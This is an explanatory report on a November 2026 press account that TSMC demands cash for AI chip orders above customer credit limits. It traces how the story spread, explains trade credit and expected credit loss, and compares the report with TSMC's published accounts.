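# TSMC's reported demand for upfront cash on AI chip orders above credit limits

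## How AI chips are ordered, made and paid for

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. It makes all the main families of AI processors. In November 2026 Taiwanese press reported that TSMC sets a credit limit for each customer and wants cash up front for any part of an order above that limit. Who such a demand would affect, and how, depends on which companies handle the work from blank silicon disc to working data center, and on how long each waits to be paid.

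### The companies in the chain

TSMC opened in 1987 with a commitment never to design or sell chips under its own name, which meant it would never compete with its customers. TSMC says in its 2025 annual report that this model gave rise to the "fabless" industry of companies that design and sell chips but own no factories. Nvidia and AMD, which are both fabless, design AI processors, order them from TSMC and sell them to many buyers.

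A custom chip, or ASIC, is made for one customer or one task. Large cloud companies, which rent out computing from their own data centers, increasingly want their own AI processors, and many hire a custom chip designer such as Taiwan's MediaTek, GUC or Alchip. The designer turns the client's specification into something a factory can make, pays a foundry to manufacture the chips and sells the finished chips to the client. Google's AI processor, the TPU, comes from a partnership of this kind; *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) treats it as the joint product of Google and the American chip company Broadcom. Other clients work with the foundry directly. TSMC's 2024 annual report described a growing trend of "system companies", whose main business is devices or services, doing this with semiconductors they design themselves.

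A processor also needs memory beside it and a package around it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. TSMC packages AI chips itself, and specialists such as ASE and Amkor do some of that work. Server makers then build the packaged parts into racks. The big cloud companies and the neoclouds own these racks. A neocloud, such as CoreWeave, is a company that mainly rents out AI computing power, usually from data centers it has bought with borrowed money.

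### One custom processor from order to installation

Suppose a cloud company has settled a design with a custom chip designer and wants the chips in volume. It orders them from the designer, which then places its own order with TSMC. These are separate contracts, so the cloud company will owe the designer, and the designer will owe TSMC whether or not the cloud company has paid.

TSMC then starts processing wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry makes many chips at once. Foundries charge by the wafer. TSMC's accounts don't include production times for individual chips, but they allow a rough estimate of the average. The company reported 82 days of inventory on its October 2026 earnings call, according to the Chinese transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. This means the goods on hand had cost as much to make as 82 days' worth of sales. About two thirds of the inventory was unfinished work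 at the end of 2025 (NT$188 billion of NT$288 billion, according to TSMC), and two thirds of 82 days is about 54 days. A half-finished wafer carries only part of its final cost, so production takes longer than that, and about twice as long if cost builds up evenly. An average TSMC product therefore probably spends eight to fifteen weeks in production. AI processors should take close to fifteen weeks or longer, because they use the newest processes, which have the most steps.

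A new chip takes longer still to arrive in quantity. Chiam and colleagues expected the first wafers for Trainium3, Amazon's custom AI processor, to enter production in early 2026 and output to rise steeply only in the second half of the year.

On ordinary terms, the designer owes TSMC nothing for the wafers during these months. TSMC has meanwhile bought the materials, run the machines and paid the wages, and it is holding half-made chips that only that designer can use.

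The next step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory chips into one part. In the version TSMC sells as CoWoS, several processor chips share a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that AI work requires. If TSMC does the packaging, it includes the charge in its own bill. If an outside company does it, that company bills separately. The memory is also bought separately. Chiam and colleagues describe both chip vendors and cloud companies competing to secure it, so either may end up owing the memory maker. Testing identifies defective parts, usually once on the wafer and again after packaging, and TSMC offers this too. Packaging and testing normally add some weeks. A shortage of any component can add more, since a finished processor can't be used without its memory, and the processor may already have been billed by then.

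The designer can now ship the processors and invoice the buyer. Under some contracts, the cloud company buys the processors and pays a server maker for assembly, so it owes both the designer and the server maker. Under others, the server maker buys the processors and charges the cloud company for the complete rack. The cloud company then owes only the server maker, which owes the chip's seller.

According to *TSMC's record October* (Sean, 2026), the foundry collects cash when wafers leave the factory, the server maker when racks leave, and the cloud company or neocloud only once the racks are in a powered hall and running a customer's work. This last step can come long after the others. On November 10, 2026, CoreWeave said it had more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract and just over 1.7 gigawatts active, or about 37%. Because a company signs power contracts well before it takes delivery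 of hardware, this does not mean that 63% of CoreWeave's chips are uninstalled, but it gives an idea of how far commitments in this business run ahead of income.

Payment passes up the supply chain from the company that is last to earn revenue. Until it arrives, someone has to cover the costs with savings, loans or credit from a supplier. Custom chip designers, which buy from TSMC and sell to a large client, can run short of cash.

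### Trade credit and who bears the risk

Sean's account simplifies the timing of payment, since TSMC does not receive cash on the day it ships a wafer. TSMC says payment is in principle due 30 days after the invoice date, or 15 days after the end of the month in which it issues the invoice. Under the month-end rule, invoices dated March 1 and March 31 are both due on April 15, so customers have between 15 and 45 days to pay.

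This is trade credit, in which the supplier lets the customer pay some time after delivery. It amounts to a short loan without a bank or a loan agreement, and its size follows the size of the orders. A designer that receives US$100 million of wafers every month on 30-day terms owes TSMC about US$100 million at any time. If its client triples the order, the designer soon owes US$300 million, even if its own capital has not grown.

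The supplier carries the risk because it delivers the goods before it is paid. If the customer fails in those 30 days, the supplier becomes one creditor among many, and lenders with security are generally paid first. TSMC holds no collateral or guarantee for most of what its customers owe. Repossessing custom chips would not help much because they would have no other buyer, and any chips still in production for the failed customer would add to the loss. TSMC has an arrangement to sell some of its invoices to a bank "without recourse", meaning the bank takes the loss if the customer never pays. At the end of 2025, it held NT$7.7 billion of invoices for possible sale, out of a total of NT$279 billion, so nearly all of the risk remained with TSMC.

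TSMC's *Consolidated Condensed Balance Sheet* (2026) shows that customers owed the company NT$440.9 billion (US$13.8 billion) on June 30, 2026, 87% more than a year before. About three quarters of the increase came in the first half of 2026, according to TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Revenue rose more slowly, by 43% in the first ten months of the year. Late payment does not seem to explain the difference, because TSMC said on its October call that it took 28 days on average to collect its money in the third quarter, one day less than in the previous quarter and about what its stated terms would produce. Heavy shipments toward the end of June may explain part of the increase in the amount owed.

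TSMC had not lost much to bad debts before that either. At the end of 2025, its customers were up to 30 days late on NT$15.8 billion and more than 30 days late on only NT$802,000, roughly US$25,000. TSMC had set aside NT$479 million for possible non-payment, less than 0.2% of what customers owed it. But a clean record from 2025 is weak evidence that new customers, or those whose orders have since doubled, will pay.

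### Customers, and customers' customers

A neocloud that uses Nvidia processors owes money to its lenders and perhaps to a server maker, but not to TSMC. Nvidia ordered the wafers and has to pay TSMC for them even if the neocloud collapses.

Like the neocloud, most data center owners don't buy directly from TSMC, but their problems can still reach it through the companies in between. A server maker that isn't paid may fail to pay a chip company, which may then struggle to pay TSMC. Or the chip company may pay every invoice on time but cut its next order, which leaves TSMC with no bad debt but less work for an expensive factory. A credit limit protects TSMC against unpaid bills but does very little to protect it against smaller orders. The limit also constrains data center owners only indirectly, except where a cloud company buys from TSMC under its own name.

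TSMC made chips for 534 customers in 2025 and earned 75% of its revenue from companies headquartered in North America. Its direct customers for AI chips are mainly fabless companies such as Nvidia and AMD, system companies that order processors for their own use, and custom chip designers that order for clients. TSMC also lists eight partners that it calls "value chain aggregators", which take other companies' designs through to manufacture.

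These customers vary widely in size. Nvidia overtook Apple in 2025 to become the largest, according to a Taiwan News report that user nl (2026) posted on the industry forum SemiWiki. It accounted for NT$726.9 billion, or 19% of TSMC's revenue, up from 12% in 2024. TSMC's accounts identify the customer only as "client A", and the identification as Nvidia rests on a remark by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that his company had become the top customer. Debts to TSMC are even more concentrated. Its ten largest customers owed 84% of the total at the end of 2025, down from 93% a year earlier. The other 500 or so together owed around NT$45 billion, about US$1.4 billion. One of these smaller customers could go bankrupt with little effect on TSMC's shareholders, but a change in payment terms might determine whether that customer can take on a large AI order at all.

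### A supplier with more orders than capacity

TSMC's revenue in October 2026 was NT$586.9 billion (about US$17.9 billion). Sean notes that this was the highest monthly figure in the company's published tables and 59.7% more than in October 2025. Third-quarter revenue was US$46.7 billion, and Nordqvist (2026) reported in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* that net profit for the quarter was NT$763 billion. TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of US$52.3 billion to US$54.3 billion.

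High-performance computing made up 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue and smartphones 21%. AI's share is lower than 68%, although the two are often equated, because TSMC also counts chips for personal computers, tablets, game consoles and mobile base stations as high-performance computing. TSMC's 3-nanometer process brought in a third of its wafer revenue that quarter. Chiam and colleagues calculated in March 2026 that AI processors and the other chips in AI servers and their networks would use just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

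They also expected TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years, however fast it built. TSMC would therefore seem to have little reason to worry about any one buyer, since another is waiting for the same wafers. The company is not short of money either, as it held about US$126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

TSMC has more orders than it can fill, yet it still asks how its customers will pay, and it also looks at the companies they supply. According to 张's transcript of the October call, chief executive C.C. Wei said that TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and their customers, and that it had sent staff to check on construction and power supply at American data centers. Wei called the findings good and the cloud companies well prepared. The first analyst to speak afterward asked how TSMC weighs the obstacles to AI demand, including recent funding problems.

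## What was reported in November 2026 and what TSMC has confirmed

A month after that call, on November 16, 2026, the *Commercial Times*, a Taiwanese financial daily, cited people in the industry as saying that TSMC bases how much a customer can order on credit on the customer's finances. Most later coverage of the credit limits seems to come from this article. TSMC had not confirmed the report by November 24.

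### The policy as reported

The earliest summaries appeared in Chinese financial media the same afternoon. According to Eastmoney's *AI循环融资疑虑升温 台积电拟根据各公司信用额度供应产能* (2026), which carries a text by the news agency Cailianshe, TSMC sets a credit limit for each company based on that company's balance sheet. TSMC also considers historical loss rates, competitiveness and business outlook, and estimates an expected credit loss based on the customer's risk. A customer whose order exceeds its limit has to put up additional cash. Separately, some customers have to pay first to keep the capacity they want.

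On the simplest reading, if a designer with a US$100 million credit limit orders US$150 million of wafers, it must pay US$50 million in cash. But the summary compares the limit with the value of an order, whereas suppliers usually compare it with everything the customer owes at the time. The summary also doesn't name any customers, give the size of any limit or say when the cash is due.

STAR Market Daily (2026) published a longer version less than three hours later, *什么信号？台积电调整产能分配机制*, also based on the *Commercial Times*. It listed the same elements but specified that competitiveness referred to the customer's products and that the outlook was medium to long term. Cailianshe had written that TSMC includes customers' finances and data center construction in its assessment of demand, which would help it decide how much capacity to build. STAR Market Daily, however, wrote that TSMC uses them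 to allocate capacity, which would help it decide who gets the chips. This second claim is much stronger, and later accounts mostly repeat it.

Both summaries link the practice to growing worry about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees the companies that buy its products.

### How the story traveled

*芯片供不应求，台积电却开始给客户“验资”？* (反熵, 2026), a contributor article published on the Chinese site TMTPost on November 18, again credited the *Commercial Times* and dated the newspaper's report to November 16. TechSpot's English-language article *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), published on November 20, instead attributed the policy to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, which had cited industry sources. The TechSpot article linked to the *Commercial Times* only for a separate story about wafer prices.

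Four days later Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged*, wrote that Kuai Keji was the first to carry the reports and that they surfaced between November 18 and 20. This is wrong, because Cailianshe was already crediting the *Commercial Times* on November 16.

The error makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because readers could take the *Commercial Times* and Kuai Keji for two newsrooms with separate sources. Kuai Keji was probably repeating the Taiwanese report, since TechSpot's account of the Kuai Keji article has the same elements in the same order, with equally vague sourcing. If so, all of these articles are based on one report from unnamed insiders.

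The insiders could work at TSMC, at one of its customers or at a brokerage, which affects how much they would know. STAR Market Daily also quotes industry insiders saying that custom chip designers have to pay for wafers long before their own clients pay them, which is a customer's view of the problem. If the same people described the credit limits, they may know well what TSMC asked of their own company but much less about how it treats its other 500 or so customers.

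### "Additional cash" and "cash upfront"

The wording changed over time. Among these accounts, "cash upfront" first appears in a Crosscheck fact-check dated November 18, *Nvidia's "Circular Financing" and the TSMC Cash Squeeze* (2026). The phrase is part of the claim being checked, so someone had probably used it earlier.

| Date | Account | Source it credits | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
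| Nov 16 | Eastmoney (Cailianshe) | *Commercial Times* | Customer pays additional cash |
| Nov 16 | STAR Market Daily | *Commercial Times* | Customer makes up the difference with additional cash |
| Nov 18 | 反熵 | *Commercial Times* | Customer puts up additional cash |
| Nov 18 | Crosscheck | None in the claim it tested | TSMC demands "cash upfront" |
| Nov 20 | TechSpot | Kuai Keji | Customer pays the excess in cash; the headline has "pay in advance" |
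| Nov 24 | Faisal | Kuai Keji | Customer pays the excess in cash, under the heading "Cash up front" |

In the Chinese texts, only customers that reserve capacity have to pay early, while those whose orders exceed their credit limit have to provide more cash. The phrase "cash upfront" combines these two separate requirements.

It is partly right, since cash that replaces credit has to arrive by the time TSMC delivers. But a designer that pays on delivery loses only the 15 to 45 days that TSMC normally gives it to pay. A designer that pays when it places the order also goes without the money during production, which probably takes another three months or more for an AI processor. The November 16 summaries fit either arrangement.

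The list of factors also changed. Cailianshe's "historical loss rate" became "past defaults" in TechSpot's article and "payment history" in Faisal's. A payment history describes a single company, but a loss rate may be an average over many customers, so a company that has always paid on time could still be in a group with a poor rate.

### When the practice began

Cailianshe, STAR Market Daily and Faisal cite no document or event that would show when TSMC began setting credit limits. Cailianshe wrote in its headline that TSMC plans to supply capacity according to credit limits, but its text describes limits that TSMC already sets. The headline's 拟 ("plans to") may be a careless shortening of 拟定 ("draws up"), the word used in the text. STAR Market Daily wrote that TSMC had already set up its credit assessment, though it also presented this as a change. Faisal wrote that TSMC "has begun" setting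 limits.

Parts of the policy are clearly older than November. STAR Market Daily reported that customers' advance payments to TSMC stood at NT$234.2 billion (about US$7.3 billion) at the end of June. 反熵 reported NT$359.5 billion at the end of September, about 89% more than at the end of 2025, which implies a year-end figure of roughly NT$190 billion. According to 反熵, customers had paid most of this money to reserve capacity. TSMC was also already estimating credit losses, and had set aside money for possible non-payment in its 2025 accounts.

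The accounts offer no evidence of whether TSMC began setting individual credit limits and requiring cash above them recently or earlier. TSMC may have had limits for years and only recently lowered them or stopped making exceptions. A customer whose orders had doubled could also reach an old limit for the first time without any change at TSMC. Any of these would look like a new policy to the customer, and an insider at that company might well describe it as one.

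A similar report appeared in June 2022, when the Taipei Times (2022) relayed a story from its sister newspaper, the *Liberty Times*, that TSMC planned to cut customers' payment period from 30 days to 15 starting in 2023. That story also relied on sources at companies in the supply chain, and the reason given was that TSMC needed to manage its cash flow and fund its factories. TSMC's present terms match that plan only partly, if at all.

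### The claim about Jensen Huang

One version of the story ties the policy to Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). He reportedly returned on November 23. Paktechstan, which published Faisal's article, ran a headline that Nvidia had brought him back after 11 days.

Crosscheck examined the claim that TSMC had started demanding cash upfront "since Huang's departure" and rated it "Unproven", which does not mean it found the claim false. The claim asserts that TSMC makes this demand, that it started doing so recently, and that it started after Huang left. Crosscheck treats the policy itself as unconfirmed and separates it from the causal explanation linking TSMC's terms to Nvidia. It rated a companion claim, about Nvidia's investments in and guarantees for AI companies,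 "Mostly True".

The dates give little support for a causal link. The *Commercial Times* report came four days after the resignation, and two of those days were a weekend. The report describes an assessment of every customer based on its balance sheet and several other factors. A company is unlikely to design and start using such a system in a few days, though TSMC could have made a quick decision about one or two customers. The November 16 summaries don't mention Huang.

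The order of events doesn't rule out a smaller effect. If TSMC already had limits, the upheaval at Nvidia may have made it stricter with customers that depended on Nvidia's support. A policy that began with Huang's absence should ease after his return, but Faisal wrote only a day after the reported return, too soon for any such change to show.

### Export rules and wafer prices

TSMC also tightened its terms for Chinese customers that week, for a different reason. AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), published on November 20, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that TSMC was suspending some advanced orders it had previously accepted from Chinese chip designers, and generally limiting the affected customers to older technology. TSMC was responding to new US export rules meant to close a route by which Chinese companies could still get powerful AI processors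 made.

Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, described how the rules affect chips made with 16- and 14-nanometer processes, which are about ten years old. A foundry can no longer rely on the customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a design is, and designers have to prove that their chips comply. The rules could therefore also delay chips for phones, televisions and cars.

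A customer above its credit limit can reportedly go ahead with an order by paying cash. Cash isn't enough for a Chinese designer whose chip falls under the export rules. The designer also needs to show what the chip can do, and if the chip is too powerful, TSMC may not make it. A delay at a Chinese designer in late November is therefore weak evidence about the credit limits unless the designer gives the reason, though readers could easily confuse the two matters because Faisal covers both in one article.

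Higher wafer prices are also a separate matter, but they reduce the number of wafers a credit limit covers. TechSpot reported that Taiwanese chip designers had started to receive notices of price increases for early 2027, and that customers of TSMC and other foundries should expect to pay between 10% and more than 20% extra. If prices rise by 20% and a customer's limit stays the same, a limit that used to cover 1,000 wafers will cover only 833. The customer would then need cash for the remaining 167, even if its order hasn't grown.

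### What TSMC has said

Faisal, who was still waiting for a confirmation or a denial, wrote on November 24 that TSMC had neither confirmed the reports nor announced a new policy. The article's headline could mislead a quick reader because it describes TSMC as commenting on AI chip orders "even as it tightens credit". The comment came from Cliff Hou, a senior vice president, who said that customers had not changed their orders. Faisal doesn't report any remark by Hou about credit.

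TSMC has discussed customers' finances in connection with capacity planning. According to STAR Market Daily, chief executive C.C. Wei said on the October call that TSMC considers the cloud companies' capital spending, finances, power supply and component supply in that planning. The same article cites an October 15 research note from the brokerage CLSA, which also mentions TSMC's checks on American data centers. Those checks began at least a month before the *Commercial Times* report, although TechSpot described data center progress as something TSMC "now considers".

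These statements make the November report more believable but don't confirm it. A company that checks its customers' customers probably checks its direct customers too. But Wei was talking about cloud companies, while a credit limit would apply to the companies TSMC bills. He was also describing how TSMC decides whether demand is real. Even if a cloud company were certain to use every chip it asked for, the small designer between it and TSMC might be unable to pay for the wafers.

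Wei also said on the call that TSMC does not in principle let customers sublet or auction their capacity, according to STAR Market Daily, although a few can cooperate by licensing their masks, the patterned plates used to print a chip's circuits. A designer that can't raise the cash for part of its order therefore usually couldn't recover anything by selling that capacity to a richer company.

TSMC's silence on the credit limits is hard to interpret. Payment terms are normally private, and suppliers in many industries set credit limits without announcing them. TSMC would have little reason to comment if it had required such payments for years, but it might also stay silent if the terms were new and it was still negotiating them.

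## How a supplier sets a credit limit

Since at least early 2024, TSMC has described in its accounts how it estimates the money customers will fail to pay, in wording very close to that of the *Commercial Times* report. But estimating losses is different from limiting credit, and a supplier can do either without the other.

### Expected credit loss

A supplier that sells on credit will now and then lose money to a customer that fails. Its average loss, the expected credit loss, is the product of three numbers:

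Expected credit loss = probability of default × amount owed at default × share of that amount lost

In an example with invented numbers, a chip designer owes a foundry $250 million. The foundry estimates a 2% chance that the designer will default within a year, and expects to lose 60% of the debt if that happens. The expected loss is 0.02 × $250 million × 0.60, or $3 million.

The expected loss depends on how long an invoice is outstanding. An invoice on 30-day terms is at risk for a month, and if the risk of default is spread evenly over the year, the chance of default in that month is about 0.17%. The expected loss on one month's invoices is then $250,000, which over twelve months adds up to $3 million again.

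Companies that follow IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for financial instruments, have had to record losses of this kind since 2018. Under the older standard, they waited for evidence that a customer was in trouble. Now they estimate a loss as soon as they have an unpaid invoice, using past losses, present conditions and reasonable forecasts. They deduct this estimate, called a loss allowance, from what customers owe.

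### Why a supplier also caps the total

The foundry in the example will probably lose nothing, but it will lose $150 million if the designer fails. Its actual loss will almost certainly not be $3 million.

The average loss is more useful to a foundry with many small customers. If 100 designers owe it $2.5 million each, with the same risk, the expected loss is still $3 million, but there is about a 95% chance that the actual loss will be $6 million or less. The 95% figure assumes the designers fail independently. If they all sell to AI data centers, they could get into trouble together, and the foundry's risk would be closer to that of a single large debt.

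A credit limit caps the amount owed, the part of the formula that the supplier controls most directly. The foundry can't do much about the designer's chance of failing. It can reduce the share it would lose by asking for collateral or a guarantee, but the designer may have neither. It can always refuse to ship more on credit once the designer owes $150 million, which reduces the worst loss to $90 million and the expected loss to $1.8 million. A supplier can also work backward from the most it is willing to lose on any one customer. If that is $90 million, dividing by 60% gives a limit of $150 million. Many suppliers also compare the limit with the customer's capital, since a debt that is large relative to that capital is harder to repay.

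A shortage of capacity makes it more expensive for TSMC to give credit to weak customers. Its production costs were about 32% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so chips that it sells for $250 million cost around $80 million to make. If TSMC had idle machines, it could afford to be generous, because even a bankrupt designer that paid only 40% of its bill would cover those costs. But TSMC has more orders than it can fill and could have sold the same capacity to a customer that pays in full, so the default costs it $150 million. This may be one reason for a foundry with a full order book to become stricter about credit.

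### What each reported factor measures

The reported assessment starts with the customer's balance sheet, which informs two parts of the formula. A designer with plenty of cash and little debt is less likely to default. If it does fail, the balance sheet indicates roughly how much a supplier without collateral would recover. A designer that has pledged its inventory and its clients' unpaid invoices to a bank would leave little for TSMC. But balance sheets go out of date quickly, and a designer's debt to TSMC can double between one quarterly report and the next.

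A historical loss rate combines the probability of default with the share lost. A supplier that loses $1.20 on every $100 of credit may have seen 2% of its customers' debt default and lost 60% of that amount, or seen 1.2% default and lost all of it. TSMC added NT$129 million to its loss allowance in the first half of 2026. The only other change to the allowance was a small currency adjustment, so TSMC wrote off no customer debt against it. It also wrote off none in the first half of 2025. Without write-offs in either period, TSMC's historical loss rate contains very little information, and the estimate has to depend mostly on judgment about the other factors.

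Competitiveness affects the probability of default, but slowly. A designer that has just lost its main client to a rival can probably still pay this month's invoices. It gets into trouble later, when it has no new project to replace the old one. Competitiveness could also affect the share lost in a default if someone else would buy the failed customer's chips, but this doesn't apply to custom chips.

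A customer's business outlook affects both its probability of default and the amount it will owe, because a growing customer buys more. STAR Market Daily wrote that TSMC considers the medium-to-long-term outlook, which is an odd factor to use in setting a credit limit because it has little bearing on whether a customer pays invoices due within 45 days. That outlook matters much more when a foundry is deciding whether to build capacity for the customer, so STAR Market Daily may have confused the two decisions.

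The reports describe data center construction as part of TSMC's assessment of demand, but it could also affect credit risk. If a cloud company's data center is late and the company delays taking delivery of its processors, the chip designer may have to wait for payment while its bills from TSMC come due.

Faisal adds the estimated loss if the customer defaulted to the list of factors. The Chinese summaries instead list expected credit loss, which is a result of the assessment. In the example, the loss if the designer defaulted is $150 million, while the expected credit loss is $3 million.

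### Orders or unpaid invoices

Separately from these factors, a supplier also decides how much of a customer's business counts toward the limit. Suppliers usually count unpaid invoices, but the Chinese summaries refer to orders, and the choice can make a very large difference.

Suppose a customer buys $250 million of wafers a month on 30-day terms and has a credit limit of $150 million. These numbers are also invented, and the table assumes production takes three months.

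| What counts toward the limit | Amount | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invoices | $250 million | $100 million |
| Unpaid invoices and chips in production, at their selling price | $1 billion | $850 million |
| A year's orders | $3 billion | $2.85 billion |

If only unpaid invoices count toward the limit, the customer is always $100 million over it. It could pay $100 million of each month's bill on delivery, or pay every invoice after 18 days instead of 30, since 18 days of purchases come to $150 million. Either way, it needs an extra $100 million only once, but it can't use that money for anything else while the orders continue. A financially healthy company could probably borrow it.

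If a full year's orders count toward the credit limit, 95% of the customer's purchases are above it. If the customer had to pay for these when it ordered, it would need $2.85 billion before it received any wafers. Few custom chip designers could pay that much upfront, and TSMC would be offering almost no credit.

A supplier might also count unfinished chips, because it would be left with them if the customer failed. It would probably value them at cost, which for TSMC would make the excess much smaller than $850 million.

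TSMC most likely counts unpaid invoices against a customer's credit limit, since its accounts apply expected credit losses to them. Industry insiders also told STAR Market Daily that designers have to pay as soon as the wafers are finished, which sounds like payment on delivery. Apart from deposits for capacity, customers had paid TSMC only NT$55.9 billion ahead of delivery at the end of June 2026, slightly less than a year before, although its half-year revenue had grown by 36%. The figure would have been far higher if many customers had been paying for a year's orders in advance. But TSMC could have started requiring advance payment in the autumn, after the June figure.

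A supplier usually checks a customer's credit when an order arrives, by adding the new order to what the customer already owes and comparing the sum with the limit. If the sum is over the limit, an insider could easily describe the order itself as exceeding it, which may explain the word "order" in descriptions of TSMC's demand.

### What customers owed TSMC

TSMC's accounts for June 30, 2026 offer a way to test whether it was becoming more worried about its customers. The table excludes related parties, such as the custom chip designer GUC, in which TSMC has a 35% stake. Related parties owed TSMC another NT$5.2 billion, up from NT$2.3 billion a year earlier. The 2024 figures come from TSMC's accounts for the first quarter of that year.

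| | March 2024 | June 2025 | Dec 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invoices, after the loss allowance | NT$201.5 billion | NT$233.4 billion | NT$279.1 billion | NT$435.8 billion |
| Up to 30 days late | NT$9.4 billion | NT$14.3 billion | NT$15.8 billion | NT$12.3 billion |
| More than 30 days late | NT$2.3 million | NT$15,000 | NT$802,000 | NT$1,000 |
| Loss allowance | NT$545 million | NT$399 million | NT$479 million | NT$608 million |
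| Allowance as a share of the invoices it covers | 0.28% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.14% |

Unpaid invoices grew by 56% in the first half of 2026, but the loss allowance grew by only 27%. The amount overdue fell, and only about US$31 in total was more than 30 days late. TSMC attributes the change in the allowance mainly to changes in how much customers at each risk level owed. Most of the new credit therefore seems to have gone to customers that TSMC considers safe, presumably very large ones.

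So by its own estimate, TSMC faced less risk per dollar of credit in June than six months earlier. It could still have been worried about AI spending. The allowance covers invoices that customers should pay within weeks, and a company could be confident about those while doubting that the same customers could pay for their orders in 2027.

The allowance is also far smaller than the loss TSMC could take if one large customer failed. Its ten largest customers still owed 84% of the total in June, an average of around NT$37 billion (US$1.1 billion) each. If a customer owing that average failed and TSMC lost 60% of the debt, the loss would be about NT$22 billion, or 36 times the allowance. TSMC could easily absorb this, as it earned NT$707 billion in the second quarter.

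The remaining customers owed about NT$70 billion in total, and TSMC says it does not consider the concentration of credit risk among them material. If it is demanding cash from small designers anyway, it may be applying the same rules to everyone, or it may be using the demand to find out which customers have the money to pay for their orders.

### An old procedure or a new rule

TSMC says in its June 2026 accounts that it considers "historical loss ratios and customers' financial conditions, competitiveness and business outlook". It then applies an expected loss ratio to customers at each risk level. The November report contains the same elements, and the accounts from early 2024 contain nearly all of them.

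| November 2026 report | TSMC's accounts, March 2024 | TSMC's accounts, June 2026 | IFRS 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | Individual financial condition | Financial conditions | Present conditions |
| Historical loss rate | Historical experience | Historical loss ratios | Past events |
| Competitiveness | Industry and competitive advantages | Competitiveness | Not named |
| Business outlook | Outlook | Business outlook | Forecasts |
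| Expected credit loss by level of risk | Expected loss rate for each risk group | Expected loss ratio for each risk level | Expected credit loss; grouping allowed |
| Credit limit for each customer | Not in the note on receivables | Not in the notes on receivables and credit risk | Not required |
| Cash above the limit | Not in the note on receivables | Not in the notes on receivables and credit risk | Not required |

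IFRS 9 alone can't explain the match between the list in the November report and the one in TSMC's accounts, because it lets companies choose which facts about a customer to use, and TSMC itself chose competitiveness. The report's source, or the journalist who wrote it, may well have taken the list straight from the accounts.

That would make the report more convincing in one respect and less in another. TSMC has itself confirmed that it assesses customers this way, so Crosscheck's "Unproven" rating for the cash-upfront claim is no reason to doubt the assessment. But anyone can read the list in a public document, so it is no evidence that the unnamed insiders had inside knowledge. The accounts also mention payments customers make to reserve capacity. In the reported payment policy, only the individual credit limits and the demand for cash above them depend entirely on the insiders.

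TSMC's credit limits for customers are probably old too. The company says it has procedures to monitor and manage credit risk from customers. It also limits its exposure to any single bank or other financial counterparty, and adjusts these limits as market conditions and the counterparty's credit standing change. A company that limits its exposure to banks probably also limits how much a chip designer can owe it.

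Recent growth could also have pushed customers past old limits. Unpaid invoices rose by 3% in 2025, from the NT$270.7 billion TSMC reported for the end of 2024, and then by 56% in the first half of 2026. A customer whose limit was 30% above its debt in December, and whose debt grew at the average rate, would have exceeded the limit before the end of June. There were also complaints about TSMC's strictness in June 2022, when the Taipei Times carried its story about shorter payment periods and DIGITIMES cited industry sources saying that TSMC was tightening its terms.

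The rule may be new, because the accounts and the November report describe different uses of the assessment. In the accounts, TSMC uses it to estimate losses on chips already delivered, which costs the customer nothing, while the report says TSMC uses it to decide how a customer must pay, which can cost the customer a great deal. TSMC could have made the estimate for years and only recently started using it to set payment terms. The accounts also sort customers into risk levels, while the report describes a limit for each company. TSMC's note on credit risk in the accounts mentions limits for banks but not for customers, although TSMC may consider customer limits too sensitive to publish.

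TSMC's collection times show no sign of a broad change in payment terms before October. TSMC took an average of 25 days to collect payment in the third quarter of 2025, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), and 28 days a year later. The average should have fallen if TSMC had been making many customers pay on delivery. But the largest customers dominate the average, so stricter terms for a few small designers could easily go unnoticed. It also can't reflect a rule that began in October or November.

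TSMC seems more likely to be enforcing existing credit limits more strictly than introducing a new system. Credit limits are common in business, and they have little effect unless the supplier demands cash for orders above them. The difference matters to a chip designer because it could try to negotiate a higher limit under an existing system, perhaps by offering a bank guarantee, but might have less room to do so under a new rule for all customers.

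## Cash above the limit, capacity prepayments and shorter payment terms

TSMC can get money from its customers earlier in several ways, and it used at least three of them before the November report. A chip designer might describe any of them as TSMC asking for cash, but they protect TSMC against different losses.

### Four ways to get money earlier

A customer that pays cash for orders above its credit limit is paying for particular wafers, so it doesn't get the money back. It pays when TSMC delivers the wafers or, on the stricter reading of the report, when it places the order. TSMC benefits because a customer it considers risky owes it less money.

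A capacity prepayment reserves future production, often more than a year ahead. TSMC says that once the agreed conditions are met, it and the customer decide together whether to refund the money or deduct it from the customer's bills. TSMC gets evidence that the customer is serious and can use the cash in the meantime. The customer takes on some risk, since it has in effect lent money to its supplier.

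A refundable deposit also reserves capacity, but the customer still pays all its bills in full and gets the deposit back separately. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* describes "guarantee deposits" of this kind, which gave customers access to specified capacity.

Shorter payment terms make the customer pay the same bill sooner after delivery, which raises the supplier's cash once, when the change takes effect. TSMC's *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* show revenue of NT$3,809 billion for the year, so if every customer had paid 15 days sooner, TSMC would have held about NT$157 billion more in cash. Shorter terms can apply to all customers, strong or weak, and not only to those that exceed a credit limit.

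### Unpaid bills and cancelled orders

Payment risk is the risk that a customer receives its chips and never pays. Cancellation risk is the risk that a customer drops its orders after the foundry has set aside or built capacity for them.

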